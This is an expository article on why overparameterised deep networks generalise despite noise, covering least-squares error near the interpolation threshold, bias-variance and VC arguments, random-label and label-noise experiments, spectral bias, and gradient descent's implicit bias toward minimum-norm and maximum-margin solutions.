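# Inductive biases of overparameterised deep networks, and why noise does not make the trained classifier arbitrary

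## Why noise was expected to decide what a network learns

A deep neural network is a function with very many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Such networks often have more parameters than they need to fit their training examples exactly. Many settings of the weights then fit those examples perfectly but give different outputs on other inputs, so something else must determine which setting training reaches. A learning method's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer some solutions to others that fit the data equally well. Gordon and desJardins quote Mitchell, who in 1980 defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" other than consistency with the examples.

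Classical statistics suggested a less welcome possibility, that noise determines which perfect fit the network learns. If the data alone cannot determine this, accidents in the data might, and the resulting network would be arbitrary.

### Classifiers and how they learn

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a label. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) uses the example of CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 images, each 32 by 32 pixels and belonging to one of ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. A network for this task passes an image x through a series of layers. The layers before the last turn x into a vector h(x), the last-layer features. The last layer is a linear classifier. It has one weight vector w and one offset b for each class, computes the score w·h(x) + b for every class, and returns the class with the highest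 score.

Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures how badly the network does on the training examples. The usual choice for classification is cross-entropy, which is small when the network scores the correct class much higher than the others. Gradient descent computes how to change each parameter to lower the loss, moves all the parameters a small step in that direction, and repeats. In practice, each step uses only a small random batch of examples, which is why the method is called stochastic gradient descent. Cross-entropy stays above zero even when the network labels every training image correctly, so training can continue long after the network stops making mistakes on them.

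A network is overparameterised when it has more adjustable parameters than it needs to fit the training data exactly. Interpolation means fitting every training example, including mislabelled ones. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, remark that state-of-the-art networks appear to interpolate. But the goal in training a classifier is generalisation, meaning accuracy on new inputs from the same source as the training data, and a perfect training score is not direct evidence of that.

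### The expectation

In *Prevalence of neural collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) wrote that a scientist with standard training in mathematical statistics might expect the final linear classifier to be "quite arbitrary and vary wildly" across trained networks, datasets and architectures. The decision boundaries, the surfaces where the predicted label switches from one class to another, would also vary chaotically. The scientist could support this view by citing overparameterisation and standard arguments that any noise in the data produces "disproportionate changes in the parameters being fit".

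Papyan and colleagues present the expectation of a hypothetical scientist in order to report measurements that went against it. But the expectation rests on standard arguments, which are correct in the setting they come from.

### Least squares near the threshold

The cleanest version concerns least squares, a standard way of fitting a line or a plane to data. Suppose an output y is a weighted sum of p input numbers plus noise,

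y = β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ + ε,

where the noise ε has variance σ². A statistician sees n examples and picks the estimate β̂ that makes the sum of squared errors on them as small as possible. If the inputs are independent standard Gaussian variables and p is at most n − 2, the expected squared distance between the estimate and the true parameters is

E‖β̂ − β‖² = σ²p/(n − p − 1).

This follows from a theorem by Belkin, Hsu and Xu in *Two models of double descent for weak features* (2019). They credit the part of the theorem that covers p up to n to Breiman and Freedman (1983).

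When n = 100, the expected squared error is about 1.02σ² with 50 parameters, 10σ² with 90, and 98σ² with 98. From 50 to 98 parameters, the error grows by a factor of 96, although the number of parameters has not quite doubled and the noise in each example is the same. At p = 99 and p = 100 the expected error is infinite. Any single dataset still gives a finite error, but very large errors are common enough that their average diverges.

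The reason lies in the input matrix X, which has n rows, one per example, and p columns, one per parameter. When p ≤ n, X defines p perpendicular directions in the space of parameters, each with a singular value s. Moving the parameters by one unit along a direction moves the list of n fitted outputs by a distance s. Least squares fits as much of the noise as it can, and fitting noise of size σ along a direction with singular value s moves the parameters by σ/s. When s = 0.1, noise of size σ shifts the estimate by 10σ and adds 100σ² to the squared error. The total over all p directions is σ² times the sum of 1/s², and for Gaussian inputs the expected value of that sum is p/(n − p − 1).

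A small singular value means that two different settings of the parameters give almost the same predictions on the examples. Suppose two of the inputs take almost the same values in all 100 examples. The data then constrain the sum of their coefficients quite well but constrain the difference very little, so noise determines the difference.

Small singular values become hard to avoid as columns accumulate. In a space of 100 dimensions, a new random column points mostly away from the first ten, but 98 columns nearly fill the space, and some combination of them comes close to cancelling. *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon* (2023) proves that no added column can raise the smallest singular value as long as the matrix has fewer columns than rows. For Gaussian inputs, the Bai–Yin law for random matrices puts the smallest singular value near √n − √p.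 With n = 100, that is about 2.9 at p = 50 and about 0.5 at p = 90, so along the worst direction the fit shrinks noise to a third of its size at p = 50 and doubles it at p = 90. The effect does not depend on solving the equations exactly. *On the Role of Optimization in Double Descent* (2021) studies gradient descent on the same problem and finds that the smallest positive eigenvalue of the feature covariance (the same singular value, squared and rescaled) controls the excess error.

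When p exceeds n, there are at least p − n perpendicular directions along which the parameters can move without changing any fitted output. With 100 examples and 150 parameters, there are at least 50 such directions, and moving a perfect fit any distance along them gives another perfect fit. Neither the signal nor the noise in the labels determines where the parameters lie along these directions. All the perfect fits minimise the least-squares criterion equally well, so the size of the error depends on how one of them is selected. If the shortest parameter vector that fits is selected, the expected error is finite again from p = n + 2 onwards. The formula shows an explosion in the error as the model approaches the interpolation threshold, the size at which a perfect fit first becomes possible. Deep networks are usually far past that threshold, so expecting the same explosion in them is a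 natural extrapolation, but the calculation does not justify it.

Large parameter errors also don't always produce large prediction errors. With independent standard Gaussian inputs, the expected squared error on a new example is exactly σ² plus the squared parameter error, which makes 99σ² at p = 98. This relation holds only when inputs vary equally in every direction. If new inputs barely vary along some direction, even a huge parameter error in that direction adds almost nothing to the prediction error.

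### Bias, variance and capacity

Statisticians describe the same danger in a more general way that also covers methods with no matrix to inspect. If we draw many training sets of the same size and fit the model to each, the predictions at a given new input will vary. The bias is the gap between their average and the best possible prediction, and the variance measures how far they scatter around that average. The expected squared error is the squared bias, plus the variance, plus the noise in the new output itself, which no method can remove. In the least-squares example, the bias is zero whenever p is below n, so the explosion in error comes entirely from the variance.

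Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992) applied this decomposition to neural networks in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*. They argued that wrong assumptions give high bias, while making no assumptions gives high variance because there are then so many parameters to estimate. They concluded that no amount of fast hardware would help and that learning complex tasks is "essentially impossible" unless the designer builds suitable biases into the machine beforehand. They also cautioned that a large number of hidden units reduces bias, to the point of interpolating the data if there are enough units, but risks adding substantial error from variance.

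Geman and colleagues' own experiments, which Neal (2019) re-examines in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, were less clear than their advice. For two simpler methods, nearest neighbours and kernel regression, the test error on handwritten digits follows the expected U shape, with the lowest error at intermediate flexibility. For neural networks, the variance fell over much of the range as the number of hidden units grew. Geman and colleagues attributed this to convergence problems and to stopping training early. Neal reads it as an early sign that the trade-off does not hold for network width. He also points out that error can be the sum of a bias term and a variance term without one having to rise when the other falls, so a change to the model can lower both.

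Statistical learning theory separately led to a similar warning, based on the capacity of a model class. A network's model class is the set of all classifiers it can produce with different weights. Its capacity is, roughly, how flexibly that set can fit arbitrary labels. The standard measure for two-label problems is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The central result, uniform convergence, is that if the capacity is finite and the training set is large enough, then with high probability all classifiers in the class simultaneously have training errors close to their true errors. Training error is then a reliable guide to true error, whichever classifier training picks.

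Neal gives the bound in a common form. With m examples and VC dimension d, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every classifier in the class:

true error ≤ training error + √[(8d ln(2em/d) + 8 ln(4/δ))/m].

With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the added term is about 0.13 when d = 10, about 0.36 when d = 100 and about 0.95 when d = 1,000. It passes 1 before d reaches 1,200, and the bound is then uninformative because an error rate can never exceed 1. The VC dimension of a network grows with its number of parameters, so the bound is useless for networks with millions of parameters.

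Finite capacity, as Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, is necessary and sufficient for a guarantee that holds whatever distribution the data come from. A class with too much capacity loses this guarantee but may still predict well on a particular kind of data, and the theorem does not determine whether it will. Neal makes the same point about variance, noting that these bounds are upper bounds and that only a lower bound that applied to realistic cases could show that big models must have high variance. The number of parameters also does not by itself determine capacity, since the family of curves sin(αx) has a single parameter, α, and infinite VC dimension.

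### Which noise, and what it could make arbitrary

"Noise" so far has mostly meant errors in the outputs, but other kinds of randomness also affect a trained network. Labels can be wrong, and Papyan and colleagues mention reports of mislabelled images in several of the standard datasets. Inputs can also be noisy, as in a blurred photograph. The sample is random too, because a different draw from the same source would have contained different pictures. Training adds randomness through the initial weights, the order of the batches, and small differences in computation between runs. Changing the label errors is a different intervention from changing the random seed, and a network could be stable under one but not the other.

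Researchers have tried to measure these contributions separately. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) splits the variance of a network's predictions into a part from the sampled training set and a part from randomness in the optimisation, while *What causes the test error?* (2020) also separates out the part from label noise. In *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Adlam and Pennington (2020) analysed a simplified network whose first layer keeps its random initial weights and whose output layer alone learns. At the interpolation threshold, the variance of its predictions can become infinite even with clean labels, and label noise worsens the effect. With clean labels, the infinite variance arises only from the combination of the sampled data and the initial weights, and averaging over either one removes it.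 A decomposition that takes the sources in a fixed order has to assign this combined term to one of them. Adlam and Pennington show that the same infinite term appears as "variance due to optimization" under one order and as variance due to sampling under the other.

The word "arbitrary" is ambiguous too. It could describe the weights, the geometry of the final layer (the lengths and angles of the class averages of the features, and of the classifier's weight vectors), or the predictions on new inputs. The weights can change without changing the other two. If all of a network's last-layer features are rotated and the classifier's weight vectors are rotated to match, the weights are different numbers, but the geometry, the scores and the predictions stay the same. Two runs from different random starts normally end at different weights, so if the expectation concerned only the weights, it would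 be correct but not very interesting.

Each statistical argument applies to only some of these. The least-squares calculation is about weights, and applies to predictions only through an assumption about the inputs. The variance and capacity arguments are about predictions, not the angles between feature vectors. Papyan and colleagues imagine a scientist who expects disorder in the final classifier and the decision boundaries because of an argument about parameters. Finding order in the final layer would not show that predictions are orderly either. Two networks could each map every training picture of a cat to a single point, with their ten class points arranged identically, and still disagree about a new picture that looks half like a cat and half like a dog, because the earlier layers determine where that picture is mapped.

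## Networks trained on random labels, 2014 to 2017

According to the capacity argument, once a network is just large enough to fit its training examples, adding parameters should only make its predictions worse, because the fit cannot improve. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014) tested this in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* by training networks with a single, increasingly wide hidden layer on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough for zero training error. The test error kept falling past that width, and it did not rise even when the weights outnumbered the training examples.

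Neyshabur and colleagues tested whether test error falls with width because wider networks can represent the true labelling more closely. They trained a tiny network (4 hidden units for MNIST, 16 for CIFAR-10) and replaced every label in the dataset with that network's prediction. A network of that size could then represent the labelling exactly, so extra width could not make the representation any closer. The test error still fell with width. They then changed 5% of the labels at random to force the larger networks to overfit, and saw no significant overfitting. Later experiments with more label noise, however, found network sizes at which the test error does rise.

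So neither the number of weights nor an explicit regulariser, meaning a device that the designer adds to training to discourage overfitting, kept these networks simple. Neyshabur and colleagues had left out even weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, and adding it improved the test error only slightly. They suggested that the optimiser itself tended to find perfect fits of low complexity, perhaps those with small weights. This would explain why width helps. A wider network can copy a narrower one by setting its extra weights to zero, so it never needs larger weights overall to fit the data perfectly and may well need smaller ones. The random batches of stochastic gradient descent were probably not responsible, because an optimiser that used all the examples at every step gave almost identical results.

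### Fitting labels that carry no information

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave every training image a random label and trained standard networks on the result without changing the optimiser's settings. Unlike randomising 5% of the labels, this left no relationship between images and labels for the networks to learn.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used small versions of two convolutional networks, Inception and AlexNet, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. They also used fully connected networks with one or three hidden layers of 512 units each. Each network has between 1.2 and 1.7 million parameters, and the training set has 50,000 images. The table gives accuracies in percent, and the runs on random labels used no explicit regulariser.

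| Network | True labels, weight decay: test | True labels, no regulariser: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 86.03 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 83.00 | 82.00 | 100.0 | 10.12 |
| AlexNet | 77.36 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 53.35 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 50.39 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

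The last column is at chance level for ten classes, as it must be. The surprising result is in the column before it. Training on random labels was also not much harder, taking only a small constant factor longer.

Zhang and colleagues also corrupted the images. They applied one fixed shuffle of the pixels to every picture, then a different shuffle to each picture, and finally replaced the pictures with Gaussian noise. The networks fitted all of these. With the separate shuffles and the Gaussian noise, the fit began to improve sooner than with random labels on real photographs. Zhang and colleagues guess that noise images lie further apart than photographs of the same class, which makes it easier to attach an arbitrary label to each.

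The experiments also covered intermediate levels of noise, replacing each label with a random one with probability p. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every p, while the test error rose steadily with p until it reached 90%. So the networks picked up whatever signal remained, even while fitting the noise.

ImageNet is a harder test, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. Zhang and colleagues trained a full-size Inception network on it with random labels, and the network reached 95.20% training accuracy without any tuning for the purpose. When trained on the true labels, it reached 77.84% test accuracy with three regularisers: weight decay, dropout (switching off random units during training) and data augmentation (randomly cropping and recolouring the images). Without any of them, it reached 59.80%, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

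Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is neither necessary for good generalisation nor sufficient by itself. The CIFAR-10 results support this well. On ImageNet, the regularisers raise accuracy by a substantial 18 percentage points, though the network without them still does far better than guessing. A regulariser did separate real labels from random ones in one case, when AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit the random labels on CIFAR-10.

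### What the experiment refutes

The experiment refutes the explanation that networks generalise well because they can learn only a small set of functions. Inception without regularisers had zero training error on CIFAR-10 with both the true and the random labels, but its error on new images was about 14% with the true labels and 90% with the random ones. The architecture, optimiser and images were the same, so any guarantee that depends only on those must allow a gap of 90 points between training and test error, and therefore cannot explain a gap of 14. Random labels make a high true error unavoidable, and Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that if the effective model class were simple, the training error would have been high too.

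This covers the VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a model class can match random labels on the given inputs. It also covers uniform stability, which bounds how much the trained model can change when one training example changes, because that bound does not depend on the labels.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer needs no more than 2n + d weights to produce any n outputs on any n distinct inputs of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10, cropped as in their experiments to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, that makes 102,352 weights. The construction projects the inputs onto a line and sorts them. Each hidden unit has a threshold just below one of the inputs and outputs zero for all earlier inputs. The first unit's weight can then be set to make the first output correct, the second unit's weight to correct the second output without changing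 the first, and so on. Gradient descent does not necessarily find a solution like this one, but the proof shows that a network of this size has enough capacity to fit random labels.

The experiment does not show why training on true labels leads to good predictions. After 2014, small weights were the obvious candidate explanation. Zhang and colleagues examined this idea in a linear model, where the minimum-norm fit, the exact fit with the shortest parameter vector, is easy to compute. On MNIST, this fit had a test error of 1.2% and a norm of about 220. After a wavelet transform of the images, the error halved while the norm rose to 390. The comparison is not quite fair, because the two norms belong to different sets of features, but it shows that a smaller norm does not by itself mean better predictions.

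### Patterns before noise

The networks can memorise random labels, so perhaps they also memorise real data and their good predictions are a by-product. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) tested this in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* by comparing how training proceeds on real data and on noise.

Researchers trained a network for one epoch, a single pass through the data, from 100 different random starts, and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. If the network stored each example separately, all of them should be about equally hard. On real data, the network classified many examples correctly nearly every time and others incorrectly nearly every time. When the inputs were pure noise, the differences between examples were no larger than chance would produce. Real images with random labels did not fit the chance pattern, which suggests that the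 network was using features shared between images even when the labels were random. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) supports that reading. Training a network on random labels first sometimes helped it learn a later task on fresh images, and sometimes hurt, because the later layers had specialised.

Arpit and colleagues then measured how complicated the learned function was. They calculated the share of held-out images whose predicted label they could flip with a change too small for a person to see. A high share means decision boundaries run close to many images. The share was higher for networks trained on noise, and it grew during training.

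The most important experiment randomised between 20% and 80% of the training labels. Accuracy on held-out data peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set, then declined as the network fitted the wrong labels. During the decline, there was a sharp rise in the share of images whose predicted class a small change could flip. So the network learned patterns common to many examples first and the individual exceptions later. Regularisers could affect the two stages differently. Dropout in particular held back the fitting of random labels without reducing accuracy on real data, which qualifies Zhang and colleagues' conclusion about regularisation.

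Arpit and colleagues define memorisation as whatever networks do when they train on noise, and they find that learning real data appears to differ from this. Their result does not rule out that a network also stores individual real examples. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) cites work in which high test accuracy requires some memorisation, and reports that researchers still disagree about which parts of a network memorise.

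There is also some evidence on whether memorising networks are arbitrary in the sense of differing from one another. A survey, *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), describes a comparison in which the early layers of all the networks were equally similar, while the deep layers were much more alike among networks that generalised than among networks that memorised. *Neural Network Memorization Dissection* (2019) reaches the conclusion that networks have "one way to learn and N ways to memorize". If that is right, the classical expectation of arbitrariness is a fair description of a network trained on pure noise, at least for its internal features. (The symmetric final layer is a separate matter, as it can appear on random labels too.)

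### How wrong labels cancel

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, adding noise also reduced the number of correct labels. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, separated these effects by keeping all the correct labels and adding randomly labelled examples. With 100 random labels per clean one, a convolutional network reached 91% accuracy on clean MNIST test images. On CIFAR-10, a 101-layer network reached 85% with ten random labels per clean one. On ImageNet, with five random labels per clean one, the correct class was among a network's top five predictions 70% of the time.

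The correct label can be the most common one even when most labels are wrong. Suppose a training set has 1,000 correctly labelled images of a 3 and 100,000 images of 3s with uniformly random labels. About 10,000 of the random labels go to each digit, so "3" appears about 11,000 times in total and every other digit about 10,000 times. Chance moves each total by only about 95, so "3" is easily the most common label although 89% of the labels are wrong. With 10 correctly labelled images and 1,000 randomly labelled ones, the proportions are the same, but "3" leads by about 110 to 100 and chance moves each total by about 9, so a wrong digit will often be the most common label. A larger dataset makes the correct label more likely to lead because the expected lead grows in proportion to the number of examples, while the random variation grows only with its square root.

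Rolnick and colleagues found that their network needed more clean labels as the proportion of random labels rose. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, it needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were ten random labels per clean one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. They suggest that the network can learn despite the noise because, within each training batch, the weight changes from random labels roughly cancel while those from correct labels add up.

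If a careless annotator instead labels 60% of all 3s as "8", the network will learn to classify 3s as 8s, and more data from the same annotator will only make this more certain. This happens only when the wrong label is more common than the correct one. Rolnick and colleagues skewed the random labels towards particular wrong classes, and accuracy barely changed until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the right one. Their noise depended only on an image's class. A network could do much worse with an annotator who misreads one style of 3, because the wrong label could be the most common one within that style even if it is rare overall.

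In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022), Priebe, Huang and colleagues proved a version of the voting argument. With K classes and uniform noise, certain networks approach the best possible classifier as the data grow, if the probability of a wrong label is below (K − 1)/K. For ten classes the limit is 90%, where all ten labels are equally likely.

Voting does not fully explain the behaviour of networks that fit every label. Rolnick and colleagues mostly repeated the same images with different labels, so their networks could not have fit every label, since a function gives each image only one. A smaller check with distinct images gave essentially the same results. But a network that fits a wrong label goes against the vote at that image, and the remaining question is how far the error extends around it.

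### Smooth components first

Spectral bias, the tendency of networks to learn the low-frequency parts of a function first, is one mechanism that would produce the order Arpit and colleagues saw. Any function can be written as a sum of waves, and low-frequency waves change more slowly from one input to the next than high-frequency ones. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves. It learned the slow waves first, even when the fast ones were up to ten times larger. Random changes to the trained weights also damaged the fast waves more than the slow ones.

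Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, use the neural tangent kernel to explain why networks learn the smoother components of a target first. The kernel measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on another. For very wide networks, it determines how the target splits into components, and training reduces the error in each at its own rate. In the simplest case, the error remaining after time t is proportional to e^(−λt), where λ is larger for smoother components. At t = 5, a component with λ = 1 has less than 1% of its initial error left, while one with λ = 0.01 has about 95%.

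Similar images get unrelated labels when the labels are random, so a function that fits them has to change over short distances. The energy of random labels is spread over all frequencies, with only a small part in the smooth components that training fits early. Rahaman and colleagues tested this link on MNIST by adding a ripple to the targets for a two-digit task. A low-frequency ripple hurt the network's best performance on clean held-out data, but a high-frequency ripple hardly affected it, because the network fitted the digits first and the ripple later. The error on clean data dipped and then rose again, which Rahaman and colleagues connect with the peak in Arpit and colleagues' experiments.

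*Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks* (2022) extends the theory beyond toy networks to deep convolutional and residual networks (whose layers add corrections to their input), as long as they stay close to the kernel description. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, measured the bias in image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They found that changes to training that improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to give functions with higher frequencies overall but lower frequencies near the examples of each class. Smoother functions are therefore not always better, since a good classifier has to change quickly somewhere between the classes.

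### Corrupted inputs

Recent work has turned to the opposite case, in which the labels are correct but the images are damaged. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) compares how much different kinds of damage to training images reduce networks' accuracy. Random pixel noise reduced accuracy less than blurring or pixelation, which the paper links to spectral bias. Pixel noise may also do less harm partly because it differs from image to image and so averages out, whereas blurring removes the same fine detail from every image, and adding more blurred images does not restore it.

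In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) replaced each pixel of each training image, with probability p, by a random value. They kept the labels correct and tested on clean images, using MNIST and two similar datasets, one of clothing and one of Japanese characters. At p = 0.8, when a person can hardly recognise anything, fully connected networks still classified about 70% or more of the test images correctly on all three datasets.

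They then worked out what such a network computes, for very wide networks that fit every training label under squared error. When p is close to 1, the training images are almost pure noise and the kernel treats them all alike. Each image then adds to its class's score in proportion to its slight overlap with the test image. Summed over a class, the noise mostly averages out and the class average remains. The network picks the class i with the largest

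(1/d) Σₖ xₖ(mᵢₖ − mₖ),

where x is the test image with d pixels, mᵢₖ is the average of pixel k over the clean images of class i, and mₖ is its average over all classes. It compares the new image with one average picture per class, and for suitably normalised data this holds for any depth and a wide range of activation functions and noise distributions.

The noise leaves a random error in each score. With N training images and C classes, the signal-to-noise ratio (squared mean over variance) grows as (1 − p)²dN/C. Going from 90% to 95% corruption halves 1 − p, so keeping the same ratio takes four times as many images. Tahmassebpur and colleagues tested the dependence on N and d at p = 0.97 by fitting a line on logarithmic axes. Theory predicts a slope of 1, and they obtained 1.03.

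A simple formula gives the network's average predictions even though the network fits every label and its training data are nearly all noise, contrary to the old expectation that such a classifier would be arbitrary. The formula describes trained networks well only above about 90% corruption, and the closest checks used wide networks and squared error, unlike the first experiment. Accuracy also depends on the dataset, because the formula could not distinguish two classes with the same average image.

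## Which perfect fit gradient descent selects, 2017 onwards

The experiments with random labels did not explain why a network reaches one perfect fit rather than another. Part of the explanation may be the optimiser's implicit bias, a tendency to reach certain perfect fits because of how it updates the weights, not because of any term in the loss. For linear models and some simple networks, researchers have proved which fit gradient descent selects, so we can describe the result of a training run without following its steps. The proofs also show which incidental details of training can change that result.

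### Least squares from a zero start

Take a linear model with more weights than examples, and suppose that some choice of weights fits all the examples exactly. Gradient descent on the squared error ½ Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)² repeats the step

w ← w − η Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ,

where η is the step size. Each step adds some multiple of each input vector to w. If w starts at zero, it is therefore always a weighted sum of the inputs, w = Σᵢ αᵢxᵢ, or in the language of linear algebra it stays in their span. With small enough steps the error goes to zero, so training ends at a weighted sum of the inputs that fits every example.

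That endpoint is the minimum-norm solution. To see why, let v be any other perfect fit. Then v and w give the same output on every training input, so (v − w)·xᵢ = 0 for every i. Since w is a sum of multiples of the inputs, (v − w)·w = 0 as well. By Pythagoras,

‖v‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖v − w‖²,

so v is longer than w. As Zhang and colleagues point out, stochastic gradient descent also adds only multiples of inputs, so it stays in the same span, and if it reaches a perfect fit, it reaches this one. *Theory of Deep Learning III* (2018) proves convergence to the minimum-norm solution for both methods. The random order of the examples changes the route but not the destination.

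The smallest example has two weights and one data point, with input (1, 2) and label 5, so a perfect fit satisfies w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. Starting from (0, 0) with η = 0.1, gradient descent moves to (0.5, 1), then to (0.75, 1.5), and each later step halves the remaining distance to (1, 2). That solution has length about 2.24. Other perfect fits are longer, such as (0, 2.5) with length 2.5 and (5, 0) with length 5.

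Suppose an error changes the label from 5 to 5.5. Gradient descent now reaches (1.1, 2.2), so a 10% error in the label changes each weight by 10%. The minimum-norm solution is always a linear function of the labels, so the weights change in proportion to the size of the error. The change can still be large if the input matrix has small singular values, as happens near the interpolation threshold.

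The starting point does affect which solution gradient descent reaches. From (4, 0), the output is 4 and the error is 1, so gradient descent adds 0.2 × (1, 2) and stops at (4.2, 0.4). The example determines how far the weights move along (1, 2), but their component in the perpendicular direction (2, −1) keeps its initial value. For the new input (1, 0), the weights (1, 2) predict 1 and the weights (4.2, 0.4) predict 4.2, so a random starting point makes part of the prediction random.

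Weight decay removes this leftover, because it shrinks the weights at every step and the squared error has no gradient along (2, −1). With η = 0.1 and a penalty of 0.005‖w‖², that component loses 0.1% per step, and less than 1% of it remains after 5,000 steps. The penalty also makes the fit slightly imperfect, with final weights of about (0.998, 1.996). *Minnorm training* (2018) applies a related idea to deep networks by shrinking the weights in the "frozen subspace" where no data lie. It reports better generalisation and less sensitivity to the initial weights than with ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Deep networks cannot start with all their weights at zero, because the gradient vanishes there. How much the scale of their random initial weights matters has to be measured.

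### Logistic loss and the maximum margin

Classifiers usually minimise the logistic loss or cross-entropy, its version for many classes. If a linear classifier with weights w labels every training example correctly, doubling w doubles the scores, which lowers the loss without changing the labels. No finite weights reach the minimum, so the weights keep growing, and there is no shortest perfect fit for them to settle at. But the predicted labels depend only on the direction of w, which may settle even as the length of w keeps growing.

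Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that it does. Let the labels yᵢ be +1 or −1. For any dataset that a linear classifier can separate, any starting weights and any small enough constant step size,

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where t is the number of steps and ŵ is the shortest vector for which yᵢ ŵ·xᵢ ≥ 1 for every example. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets and never grows faster than log log t. The term ŵ log t therefore outgrows it, and the direction of w converges to the direction of ŵ.

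This direction has the largest margin, which is the smallest distance from the decision boundary to any training example. The distance to example i is yᵢ w·xᵢ/‖w‖. If we scale w so that the smallest value of yᵢ w·xᵢ is 1, the margin is 1/‖w‖, so the shortest such vector gives the largest margin. Gradient descent therefore finds the same classifier as a support vector machine, an older method that maximises the margin explicitly, even though the training loss has no term for the margin.

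This happens because of the shape of the loss. When an example has a large correct score s = y w·x, its logistic loss is close to e^(−s), and its contribution to the gradient is scaled by about the same amount. This scaling factor is about 150 times as large for an example with a score of 10 as for one with a score of 15. When the weights double in length, the scores become 20 and 30, and the ratio rises to about 22,000. In the long run, only the examples nearest the boundary, the support vectors, move the weights. The weights then become a sum of support vectors with non-negative coefficients, which is the condition for a maximum margin.

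The exponential also makes convergence slow. With one example of length 1, the score s grows at rate e^(−s), so s is about log t and the loss is about 1/t. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, the loss falls a thousandfold while log t only doubles, from 6.9 to 13.8. The gap between the current margin and the best possible one shrinks like 1/log t, so it only halves.

In theory, the initial weights eventually stop mattering, but this can take longer than any real training run. For example, if the input is again (1, 2), now with the label +1, and the weights start at (4, 0), they are initially 63° away from the maximum-margin direction (1, 2). With the exponential loss e^(−s) and a step size of 1, the weights after a million steps are about (6.3, 4.6). The loss is about 0.0000002, but the angle is still 27°. After a trillion steps, it is 15°. As in least squares, the component along (2, −1)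 never changes, so the angle shrinks only because the component along (1, 2) grows.

Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs without a regulariser. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, its error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, while its cross-entropy on those images rose from 0.52 to 1.18. According to the theory, the loss can rise while the error falls because every score grows with the weights, including the wrong scores on held-out images that the network still misclassifies. The error was already 9.1% at epoch 400, when the network still misclassified 0.07% of the training images, so the next 3,600 epochs lowered it by only 0.2 percentage points.

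The theorem depends on the exponential tail of the loss. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019) studied which tails lead to the maximum margin and how fast. According to Soudry and colleagues' summary of that work, losses with polynomial tails do not lead to the maximum margin, and normalising the gradient can make convergence much faster for the exponential loss. Soudry and colleagues also proved a matching result for cross-entropy with several classes. For almost all separable datasets, the weight vectors of all the classes, taken together, converge in direction to the smallest weights that keep the correct score at least a fixed amount above every other score.

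A more serious restriction for deep learning is that the theorem assumes the linear classifier's inputs are fixed, whereas in a deep network they are the last-layer features, which change during training. The result applies to the last layer if the features stop changing and are linearly separable. It also applies to a network in which only one layer trains, if the loss goes to zero and each hidden unit eventually stops switching on or off for each example. Even then, it describes the best classifier for a given set of features and does not determine which features the network learns. Measurements of neural collapse narrow this gap by finding one symmetric arrangement of the features.

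### Networks in which every layer trains

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) removed the assumption of fixed features for one family of networks. A network is homogeneous of order L if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by c^L. A three-layer network with no offsets and with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, is homogeneous of order 3. Doubling its weights multiplies every output by 8 and leaves the predicted labels unchanged, so again only the direction of the weights affects the labels.

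For a network with weights θ and output Φ(θ; x), Lyu and Li define the normalised margin as the smallest value of yᵢΦ(θ; xᵢ), divided by ‖θ‖^L. They prove that once the loss is low enough to guarantee that the network fits every training label, a smoothed version of this margin never falls. For the exponential loss, the smoothed margin is log(1/loss)/‖θ‖^L, and it approaches the exact margin as the weights grow. The proof splits the movement of the weights into a change of length and a change of direction, and shows that any change of direction raises the smoothed margin.

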